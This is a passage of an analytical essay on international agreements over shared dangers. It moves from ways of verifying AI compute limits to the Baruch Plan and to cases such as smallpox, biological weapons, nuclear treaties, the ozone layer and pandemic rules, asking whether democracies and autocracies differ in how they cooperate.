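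That protection weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to some published estimates, it falls 27-fold in three years. The hidden site could then match the original run in under four months, using about as much electricity as an ordinary factory. A limit on computing would therefore have to come down over time, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

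Inspectors could also count chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so an agreement could require a register of every chip sold and where it is. Checking the register takes little access because inspectors need to see only a sample. If 1 per cent of the chips have gone missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however many chips the country owns. But this check would miss chips that were never registered, such as those that smugglers brought in earlier or that a country made at home without declaring them, and China now makes advanced chips of its own.

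Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check. During training, each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would keep a full record of the training and later show inspectors that it matched the fingerprints. To see whether the record was genuine, the inspectors could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. They would not need to take the model or its data away if they did this on a sealed computer that both governments had examined and that reported only whether the record passed. The example of the ten sites lacked an instrument of this kind.

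In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check whether states are following rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been rigorously tested.

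Regime type affects some of these six methods much more than others. A device on a cable works the same way in Beijing as in California and needs no access to elections, police files or party meetings. Whistleblowers, however, need to believe they can speak without going to prison. Methods that depend on people would therefore be much weaker in a closed autocracy, and verification would have to rely more on devices. Secrecy laws would also silence some people in democracies, particularly at military sites.

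Technical verification has its own problems. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips or hidden a spying device in the monitors. Old chips without the necessary features would remain in use for years. A government might refuse to declare its military data centres because their locations are useful to an attacker, and an agreement that exempted them would leave out some of the most worrying work. Rules on how people use a finished model are even harder to check, because copies can run on small groups of chips in many places.

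States could probably start counting chips at declared civilian sites sooner than they could start any other part of the system, using methods that resemble ordinary stocktaking. Proving that no large undeclared site exists is much harder and would still depend partly on satellites and spies. No two rival governments have yet tried the full system on working data centres, so nobody knows how much cheating it would catch or how many secrets it would leak.

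## The Baruch Plan: an autocracy is offered international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic industry under an international authority if other countries did the same. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship under Joseph Stalin, refused. This episode is the closest thing to a direct test of whether an autocracy would accept a global authority over a danger to everyone, although citizens would not have elected this authority.

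### Owning the danger instead of inspecting it

In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, argued that the country's lead in atomic weapons would last no more than three or four years, and that after that only international agreement could give any security against larger bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this reasoning appeared in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal. Its main architect was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

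The drafters reasoned that the same uranium and plants can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors enforcing a simple ban would have to guess what each government meant to do with them. They saw "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in a ban that relied on inspection and policing, according to a passage quoted by HistoryCentral. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. National governments would keep only safer work, such as research reactors, under licence.

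This would make violations easier to recognize. Only the Authority could run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found a government running one would not have to establish its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would not gain a large lead. Ownership might therefore have eased the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between checking a rival and learning its military secrets. But the Authority's staff would have had to work inside every country with uranium and survey the ground for more.

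### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch kept the Authority and added penalties. States would agree in advance on punishments for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He reckoned that a government could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, so punishment had to come quickly. He therefore wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in this field alone.

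The United States would meanwhile keep its bombs until the control system was working and states had agreed on the punishments for violations. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge. The treaty would fix the stages, but Baruch gave no dates.

Acheson disliked the penalties and later wrote that they added nothing to the treaty and were almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and a United Nations vote would not make that decision easier.

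### Which side would disarm first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months (Nuremberg.media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021). The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed before international control was set up, whereas the United States wanted control first.

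| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority takes over dangerous mines and plants | All states ban atomic weapons and destroy them |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | States set up a system of control |
| Punishment | No veto | Security Council, with a veto |
| Side more exposed if the deal fails halfway | Soviet Union | United States |

In mid-1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would already have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the Americans were still armed. If the Soviet plan had collapsed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Soviet laboratories were still at work. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, and OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy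 history, explains that the country relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe.

The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn, at least formally. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation's case looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov later suggested "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the idea on 9 November. The Soviet Union could still have vetoed any punishment under this arrangement.

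At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 they had effectively failed.

### Einstein and four Soviet scientists

Albert Einstein wanted to go much further than Baruch. In 1945 he proposed that the United States and Britain invite the Soviet Union to write the first draft of a world constitution, because it was the one without the bomb, as Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported. In an open letter of October 1947, reprinted in The Mahurangi Magazine as *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), he called for a UN General Assembly elected directly by citizens and ranked above the Security Council, which was much closer to a democratic global authority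 than anything Baruch had offered.

Einstein thought the Soviet Union might drop its opposition once it saw that a world government was coming, provided it would not always be outvoted. If it still refused, he thought the others should go ahead with at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial areas, keep membership open on equal terms, and let outsiders observe their meetings. He added, in an article quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), that no member should be allowed to secede, and he admitted that this created a risk of civil war.

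Four leading Soviet scientists answered Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times* in 1947, and an American scientists' committee reprinted their essay with his reply the next year. Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues (1948), in *Doctor Einstien's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*, argued that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They wrote that the Soviet people had won their independence through revolution and war and would not hand it to a body that capitalist states controlled. They thought Einstein meant well but was helping the enemies of peace.

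Their argument was already the official line. The World Socialist Movement's *Notes by the Way* quotes a September 1947 report in which Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, told a meeting of communist parties that world government was "a slogan specially aimed at the Soviet Union". The scientists also could not safely disagree in public. Sergei Vavilov was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and his brother Nikolai, a geneticist, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943. Their essay is therefore good evidence of what the government wanted people to hear, but not of what the four men believed.

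In his reply, Einstein accepted that foreign invasions and hostility had given Russians good reason to want to be left alone. But he thought it was wrong to blame capitalism for every social and political evil, and he doubted that socialism alone would cure them. He pointed out that his critics opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it among states, because they defended unlimited sovereignty, which leaves every state free to go to war. He wrote that avoiding total destruction had to come before any other aim.

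Neither side discussed whether Stalin might object to free elections because he could lose them. The Soviet scientists could not have raised this safely, so their silence is not evidence that it was unimportant.

### Why Stalin refused

Fear of foreign inspectors is the explanation most closely tied to the Soviet form of government. Stalin's secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, supervised the bomb project, and prisoners did much of its mining and construction. The Authority's managers and surveyors would have visited these sites and could have told the world what they saw. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November 1946 is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the proposal left him a veto and addressed a public relations problem. However, in Holloway's account, the cables discuss tactics and the wording of resolutions and do not mention danger to the regime at home,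 though Stalin may not have needed to spell that out to Molotov.

There is better evidence that Stalin refused because the Americans had the bomb and he did not. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. About forty years later, in a remark that the Wilson Center quotes, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on to build a bomb whatever the negotiators agreed. In his view, Stalin also knew that Truman meant to keep the American bombs. This is only one man's memory, but it contradicts the Soviet Union's public claim that it wanted a world without atomic weapons, so Gromyko was not simply repeating propaganda. Refusing was also reasonable, because accepting might have left Stalin permanently behind, while refusing meant about three more years of American monopoly, until the first Soviet test in August 1949.

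The Soviet Union also expected to lose votes. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the Authority would have decided by majority, and the United States had the majority. The site is Russian and takes the Soviet side, but the vote of ten to none supports it on this point. A democracy could also object to being outvoted. The United States could usually count on a majority in the early UN, and it did not cast its first Security Council veto until 1970, after dozens of former colonies had joined.

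Some people suspect that Washington made an offer it expected Moscow to refuse. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman had doubts about giving up the stockpile and sharing secrets, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests. In July 1946 he told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it. That month, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

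But some people in Washington were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the years after the war as a rare time when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that they attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Truman's terms also make sense even if he did not mean to provoke a refusal. He would disarm if he could be sure of the Soviet Union, and he set conditions that put nearly all the risk of failure on the Soviet side. Moscow's three-month deadline likewise put nearly all of that risk on the United States.

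The American monopoly and the plan's order of steps therefore best explain the Soviet refusal. Fear of inspection probably strengthened that refusal, and would have mattered more if the two governments had agreed on who should disarm first.

### Would a democratic Soviet Union have accepted?

Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell disagreed about how much the Soviet form of government mattered. Russell told Einstein in 1947 that trying to conciliate Russia was useless, and said he had held his view of its government since visiting in 1920. Einstein wrote in his open letter that the United States and the Soviet Union would be rivals even if both were capitalist, communist or monarchist. In 1948 he argued that the Soviet regime would probably join a world government without compulsion if it gained from membership and had nothing to gain from aggression, according to History News Network's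 *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*.

The vote of December 1946 fits Einstein's view better. Nationalist China under Chiang Kai-shek and Egypt under King Farouk both voted for the report, though neither was a democracy. Only the Soviet Union and Poland, which it dominated, abstained. The vote followed alliances more closely than regime type, although approving the report did not commit any country to a treaty.

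Britain is a partial comparison, because it was a democracy that had helped to develop the bomb but did not yet have one. It voted for the report, but days later, in January 1947, a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Parliament did not learn of the decision until 1948. If a democracy allied with the United States would not rely on an American monopoly, a democratic Russia outside the alliance probably would not have relied on one either.

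A democratic Soviet Union would probably have rejected Baruch's terms too, but it would have had a better chance of negotiating different ones. With a free press and no labour camps, its leaders would have had less to hide from inspectors, so they could have offered early inspection in return for an early end to American bomb production. American officials might also have trusted them more. And a democratic Soviet Union might not have imposed communist governments on eastern Europe, in which case its rivalry with the United States might have been milder.

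### Would the Senate have ratified it?

Baruch told the United Nations that American participation was "subject of course to our constitutional processes". For a treaty, that meant the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 33 of its 96 members could have defeated the plan. The negotiations failed, so the Senate never voted on it.

The Senate's approval of the UN Charter in 1945, by 89 votes to 2, offered some reason for hope, but the Charter gave the United States a veto. In August 1946 the Senate accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice only on condition that the United States would decide which disputes were domestic and therefore outside the court's reach. That month Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, though it allowed a later treaty to override its terms. The November elections then gave the Republicans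 a majority in the Senate.

Under the plan, foreign managers would have run the American plants that made bomb material, and the United States could not have vetoed its own punishment if other countries accused it of cheating. Many senators who liked the idea of punishing the Soviet Union might have felt differently when they considered that the same rule applied to their own country.

There may have been no terms that both Stalin and the Senate would accept, which in Garriga's language means that their win-sets did not overlap. Baruch's penalties and slow stages made the plan harder for Stalin to accept, but dropping the penalties and offering to destroy the bombs early would probably have made it harder to win the 64 votes it needed in the Senate.

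### How far one case can go

Stalin had several reasons to refuse, and more than one may have been enough by itself, so we cannot tell from this case alone what he would have done if one of them had been absent. His rule was also personalist, and a party leadership that could remove its leader might have weighed the danger differently. Later Soviet leaders, who had bombs of their own, did accept limits on them.

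The plan's failure is better evidence about unequal bargains than about autocracy. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the Soviets refused because they believed the plan would cement American nuclear dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see an agreement on AI as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That would apply to a democracy that was behind as well as to an autocracy.

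The Baruch Plan offers only indirect evidence on whether an autocracy would accept an elected authority. Baruch's Authority was supranational, with its own staff and property and punishments that no government could veto, but nobody asked Stalin to let Soviet citizens choose its members. He refused a body that left his political system formally untouched, and would presumably have refused an elected one more firmly, since it would have kept the inspectors and added free elections. Isolating the effect of regime type would require an autocracy that was offered an elected authority while it was as well armed as its rivals and had a fair chance of winning votes, and the Soviet Union met neither condition in 1946.

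## How democracies and autocracies have handled shared dangers

Truman and Stalin could not agree on atomic energy, but later democratic and autocratic governments reached agreements on smallpox, biological weapons, nuclear arms, the ozone layer and pandemics, with very different results. None of these agreements created an elected authority, so they are evidence only about narrower forms of international authority.

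### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. In 1953, the first head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradicating it. Two years later, the World Health Assembly, where each WHO member has one vote, rejected the idea as unrealistic.

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the proposal to eradicate smallpox at the World Health Assembly's meeting in Minneapolis. He called for a ten-year campaign of compulsory vaccination and promised 25 million doses of vaccine to start it. The Soviet Union had sent no delegation to the Assembly for ten years, and *A Pox on Your Narrative* connects its return with Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to want eradication. It had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936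 but had to keep vaccinating people because travellers could bring the disease back. Health officials in the Americas had already voted for regional eradication in 1950, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations*.

The Assembly adopted the goal in 1959 but provided little money. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who later led the campaign, recalls that a struggling malaria programme took at least a fifth of WHO's funds in the 1960s. WHO's director-general thought that eradicating any disease was impossible. In 1966 the Assembly approved an intensified campaign by a margin of two votes.

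In the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the United States paid for vaccination in about 20 countries of West and Central Africa. The Soviet Union gave more than 80 per cent of the vaccine the campaign needed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. The intensified campaign cost about 300 million dollars between 1967 and 1979, and the countries that still had smallpox paid roughly two-thirds of it.

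Governments gave WHO very little power in the campaign to eradicate smallpox. It set the strategy, trained staff and coordinated supplies, but it could not send a team into a country without the government's consent. Health workers searched from house to house and offered rewards for reports of cases. International commissions certified a country as free of smallpox only after two years without a case. Some governments still hid outbreaks. Iran did not report its cases in the early 1970s, and the disease spread through Iraq to Yugoslavia, where it killed 35 people in 1972.

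In 1967 the world had an estimated 10 to 15 million cases of smallpox. Ten years later a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch the disease naturally, and WHO declared it eradicated in 1980.

Rulers had to give up little to eradicate smallpox. Vaccination gave their opponents no platform and took nothing from their supporters, and no government gained anything by keeping the disease. Governments could also rarely hide outbreaks for long, because smallpox caused an obvious rash and soon crossed borders.

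### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and about 190 states now belong to it. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself.

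The Soviet Union signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for making vaccines and medicines, as a cover for the military work. At its height the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials did not believe this, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site.

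The proof came mostly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox, but according to Alibek it was also producing the virus by the ton as a weapon in the 1980s.

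Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that autocracies comply less. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, and there is no good evidence that it kept a secret one. Other known programmes belonged to Saddam Hussein's Iraq and South Africa under apartheid, when most of the population could not vote. A free press and an independent legislature would presumably make a programme of 60,000 people harder to hide for twenty years, although the United States hid a larger one during the Second World War.

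The lack of inspection probably encouraged the Soviet violation as well as concealing it. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped, and the convention gave them no way to check.

Governments later spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat but would learn the secrets of American drug companies and of American defences against biological attack. The United States faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe even though it was an open society.

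### Who seeks nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It recognizes five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In return they can obtain civilian nuclear technology.

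In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than fifty years later only nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb rely on American protection instead. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places but binds only the states that accept it.

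At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) were democracies by most measures when they built their first bomb. Several statistical studies, including one co-written by the political scientist Christopher Way in 2009, concluded that regime type has little or no effect on whether a state seeks nuclear weapons.

Way changed his mind in a later paper, *Making It Personal*. In it, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that the earlier studies went wrong by comparing democracies with all autocracies as a single group. When they separated the types of autocracy, they found that personalist dictatorships were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes.

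A hypothetical example shows how the earlier studies could have missed this. Suppose that 20 per cent of personalist regimes seek nuclear weapons, against 5 per cent of all other regimes, including democracies. If a quarter of autocracies are personalist, about 9 per cent of autocracies seek nuclear weapons, compared with 5 per cent of democracies. Few countries have ever sought them, so a study could easily mistake a gap of that size for chance.

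Way and Weeks give two reasons why personalist leaders are more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. These leaders see the weapons as a solution to their fears about the regime's survival, and fewer people at home can stop them. A dictator may also keep his army weak so that it cannot overthrow him, which would make a bomb a convenient substitute against foreign enemies. But the finding depends on a small number of countries, and foreign threats could partly explain it, since a leader who feels threatened from abroad may both concentrate power and start a weapons programme.

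Personalist rulers do not always succeed in building nuclear weapons. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraq and Libya, which both tried and failed. She notes that such rulers dominate decisions at the expense of formal state institutions, which a nuclear programme needs to manage scientists and budgets for decades.

This matters more as personalist rule spreads. According to CNAS (2021), an American think tank, personalist regimes rose from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010. A coalition that treats all autocracies alike would probably trust party regimes too little and personalist ones too much.

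### The INF Treaty and its inspectors

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later. Inspectors watched crews destroy the missiles. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it accepted these inspections, so autocracy does not rule out intrusive inspection of secret military sites. But Mikhail Gorbachev was an unusual Soviet leader who was already opening up the country for his own reasons.

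The ban had no end date, but the treaty allowed inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. By then, neither side had the right to inspect the other to settle the matter. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing the Russian missile, and American officials also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

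The treaty therefore worked best while on-site inspections were taking place. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also at their best in those years, which may explain both the inspections and the compliance.

### New START and what followed

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328 before the pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the inspections never resumed.

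When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it stopped sending data and notifications about its forces, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* adds that Russia made its return depend on an end to American support for Ukraine, and wanted Britain and France included in any future talks. Both countries still said they were keeping to the limits. This claim could only be partly checked, because satellites can count missile silos and bombers but not the warheads on each missile.

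The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and his officials called for talks that would include China. A few days later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, as TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* reported.

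China refuses to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which have roughly 4,000 warheads each. China had about 200 in 2020 and now has more than 600, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. A freeze at present numbers would leave China permanently behind, as the Baruch Plan might have left the Soviet Union. Britain and France, both democracies, have also kept their smaller arsenals out of American and Russian treaties.

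By late September 2026, talks on a replacement had still not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday". In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they declared a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would force the three countries to comply with the declaration.

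The three leaders also promised to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest more than three years earlier. This opposition to outside authority over national leaders suited the elected president as well as the two autocrats.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere, they destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut production and use of these gases, and every country in the United Nations has since joined.

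The protocol also gives its members an unusual power. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for chemicals already listed, and the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. The two-thirds must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each state is free to ratify or not. In practice members have reached consensus, but on this one subject autocracies and democracies have accepted something close to an agency that decides by majority.

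China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They expected demand for refrigerators to grow enormously, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members therefore created a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries. It started with 160 million dollars for three years, and donors promised up to 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China 150 million dollars and India 82 million to close their CFC factories in stages, subject to audits. The fund has now spent more than 4 billion dollars.

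Besides offering money, the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join by barring members from trading in CFCs with non-members and by giving developing countries an extra ten years to make the cuts. A large democracy and a large autocracy both joined on these terms, which suggests that cost mattered more than regime type.

The protocol's members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

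Governments report their own production, so a country could hide a violation by underreporting. But anyone with a suitable instrument can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, at an American government laboratory and elsewhere, reported that the amount of one CFC, CFC-11, in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

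Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China the following year. They used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which record pollution carried by the wind, and ran weather models backwards to see where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounting for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Investigators from an environmental group had already visited Chinese foam manufacturers, several of which admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper.

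China closed illegal factories and increased inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to roughly their earlier level. Nobody had needed China's permission to detect the violation. The offenders were apparently private firms breaking Chinese law, so the government could act against them without admitting that it had cheated. The government would probably have responded differently if the gas had come from a secret weapons plant.

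### Early warnings of disease

In November 2002 people in China's Guangdong province began falling ill with a new disease, later named SARS. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, and it hid many cases in Beijing until a military doctor exposed them in April. The disease spread to almost 30 countries and killed 774 people.

WHO's members responded in 2005 by revising the International Health Regulations. A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask a government to confirm them. WHO still cannot send investigators without permission or punish a government that stays silent.

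China was again slow to share information when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019. Police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories had read the virus's genetic sequence by the first days of January 2020, but it became public only on 11 January, and officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated with a computer model that controls introduced three weeks earlier would have reduced cases in China by 95 per cent by the end of February. The model cannot show that a more open government would have acted sooner. WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

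Autocracy probably makes such delays worse, because local officials are afraid to report bad news and journalists cannot report it either. But democracies have also withheld information. Wartime censors in Britain and France played down the 1918 influenza, which became known as Spanish flu partly because newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely. In 2007 Indonesia, by then a democracy, stopped sending bird flu virus samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company was using one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

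Any government can also suffer for being honest about a danger. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from the region within days. A ruler who saw that would have learned that giving an early warning can drive away tourists and bring a country very little in return.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the abstaining countries as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. V-Dem classifies eight of them as democracies. Some of the abstaining countries were worried about sovereignty.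 The United States did not take part.

The agreement gives WHO almost no authority. It bars WHO from directing national laws or ordering lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. It covers research, supply chains and technology sharing, but does not give WHO a right to inspect laboratories or outbreak sites.

Even this agreement is not in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing both dangerous viruses and bacteria and the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. After that, it needs 60 ratifications.

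Indonesia's complaint of 2007 is still at the centre of the dispute. African governments want sharing the benefits to carry as much weight as access to samples. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them, and a manufacturer would have to accept that country's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan and India, speaking for their own regions, also wanted access and benefits on an equal footing. The governments on that side include both democracies and autocracies, and most of them share the problem that they cannot count on making their own vaccines.

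Negotiators on the WHO pandemic agreement missed a deadline in May 2026, and their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. They plan three more sessions early in 2027 and hope to finish by the World Health Assembly in May, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

### What success went with

| Case | Regime mix | Authority handed over | Inspection | Payments | Outcome |
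|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Both types, worldwide | WHO coordinates | By consent, then outside certification | Soviet vaccine, American money | No natural cases since 1977 |
| Biological weapons | Both types, worldwide | Almost none | None | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Both types, worldwide | Agency checks nuclear material | Yes, mostly at declared sites | Civilian nuclear technology | Nine nuclear-armed states |
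| INF and New START | United States and Soviet Union or Russia | None | Yes, until 2001 and 2020 | None | 2,692 missiles destroyed under INF, but both treaties have ended |
| Ozone layer | Both types, worldwide | Two-thirds can tighten existing limits | National reports and independent air monitoring | Over 4 billion dollars | About 99 per cent of controlled substances gone |
| Outbreaks | Both types, worldwide | WHO asks and advises | Only by consent | Still in dispute | Late warnings, new agreement not in force |

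Every row of the table includes both democracies and autocracies, so the mix of regimes cannot explain why some agreements worked better than others. Agreements tended to work better when outsiders could detect cheating, when poorer or reluctant states got something in return, and when cheating offered little military advantage. The efforts to eradicate smallpox and protect the ozone layer did well on all three counts, while the Biological Weapons Convention did badly on all of them. The INF Treaty suggests that inspection can offset the military temptation to cheat, at least for a time.

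The difference between democracies and autocracies is clearer in how they have let other states down. The Soviet Union cheated in secret and China concealed outbreaks, while the United States openly rejected the 2001 inspection protocol and withdrew from the INF Treaty and the WHO. This pattern fits the idea that democracies find it harder to keep secrets, but it is based on very few countries.

Five chosen cases cannot prove what caused any of these results. Five features that an agreement can either have or lack allow 32 combinations, and the table has only six rows, so several explanations will fit it equally well. The cases are also famous, so they are unlikely to include proposals that governments abandoned before they became treaties. Governments may also accept inspection mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case inspection would be correlated with success without causing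 it.

The Soviet Union is a somewhat better comparison because it behaved very differently at different times under much the same system. As a one-party state, it proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then broke it, and let American inspectors live beside a missile factory in 1988. Its leaders and its relations with the United States changed over those thirty years, but neither elections nor a free press can explain these differences in behavior.

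## Whether a democratic authority can have undemocratic members

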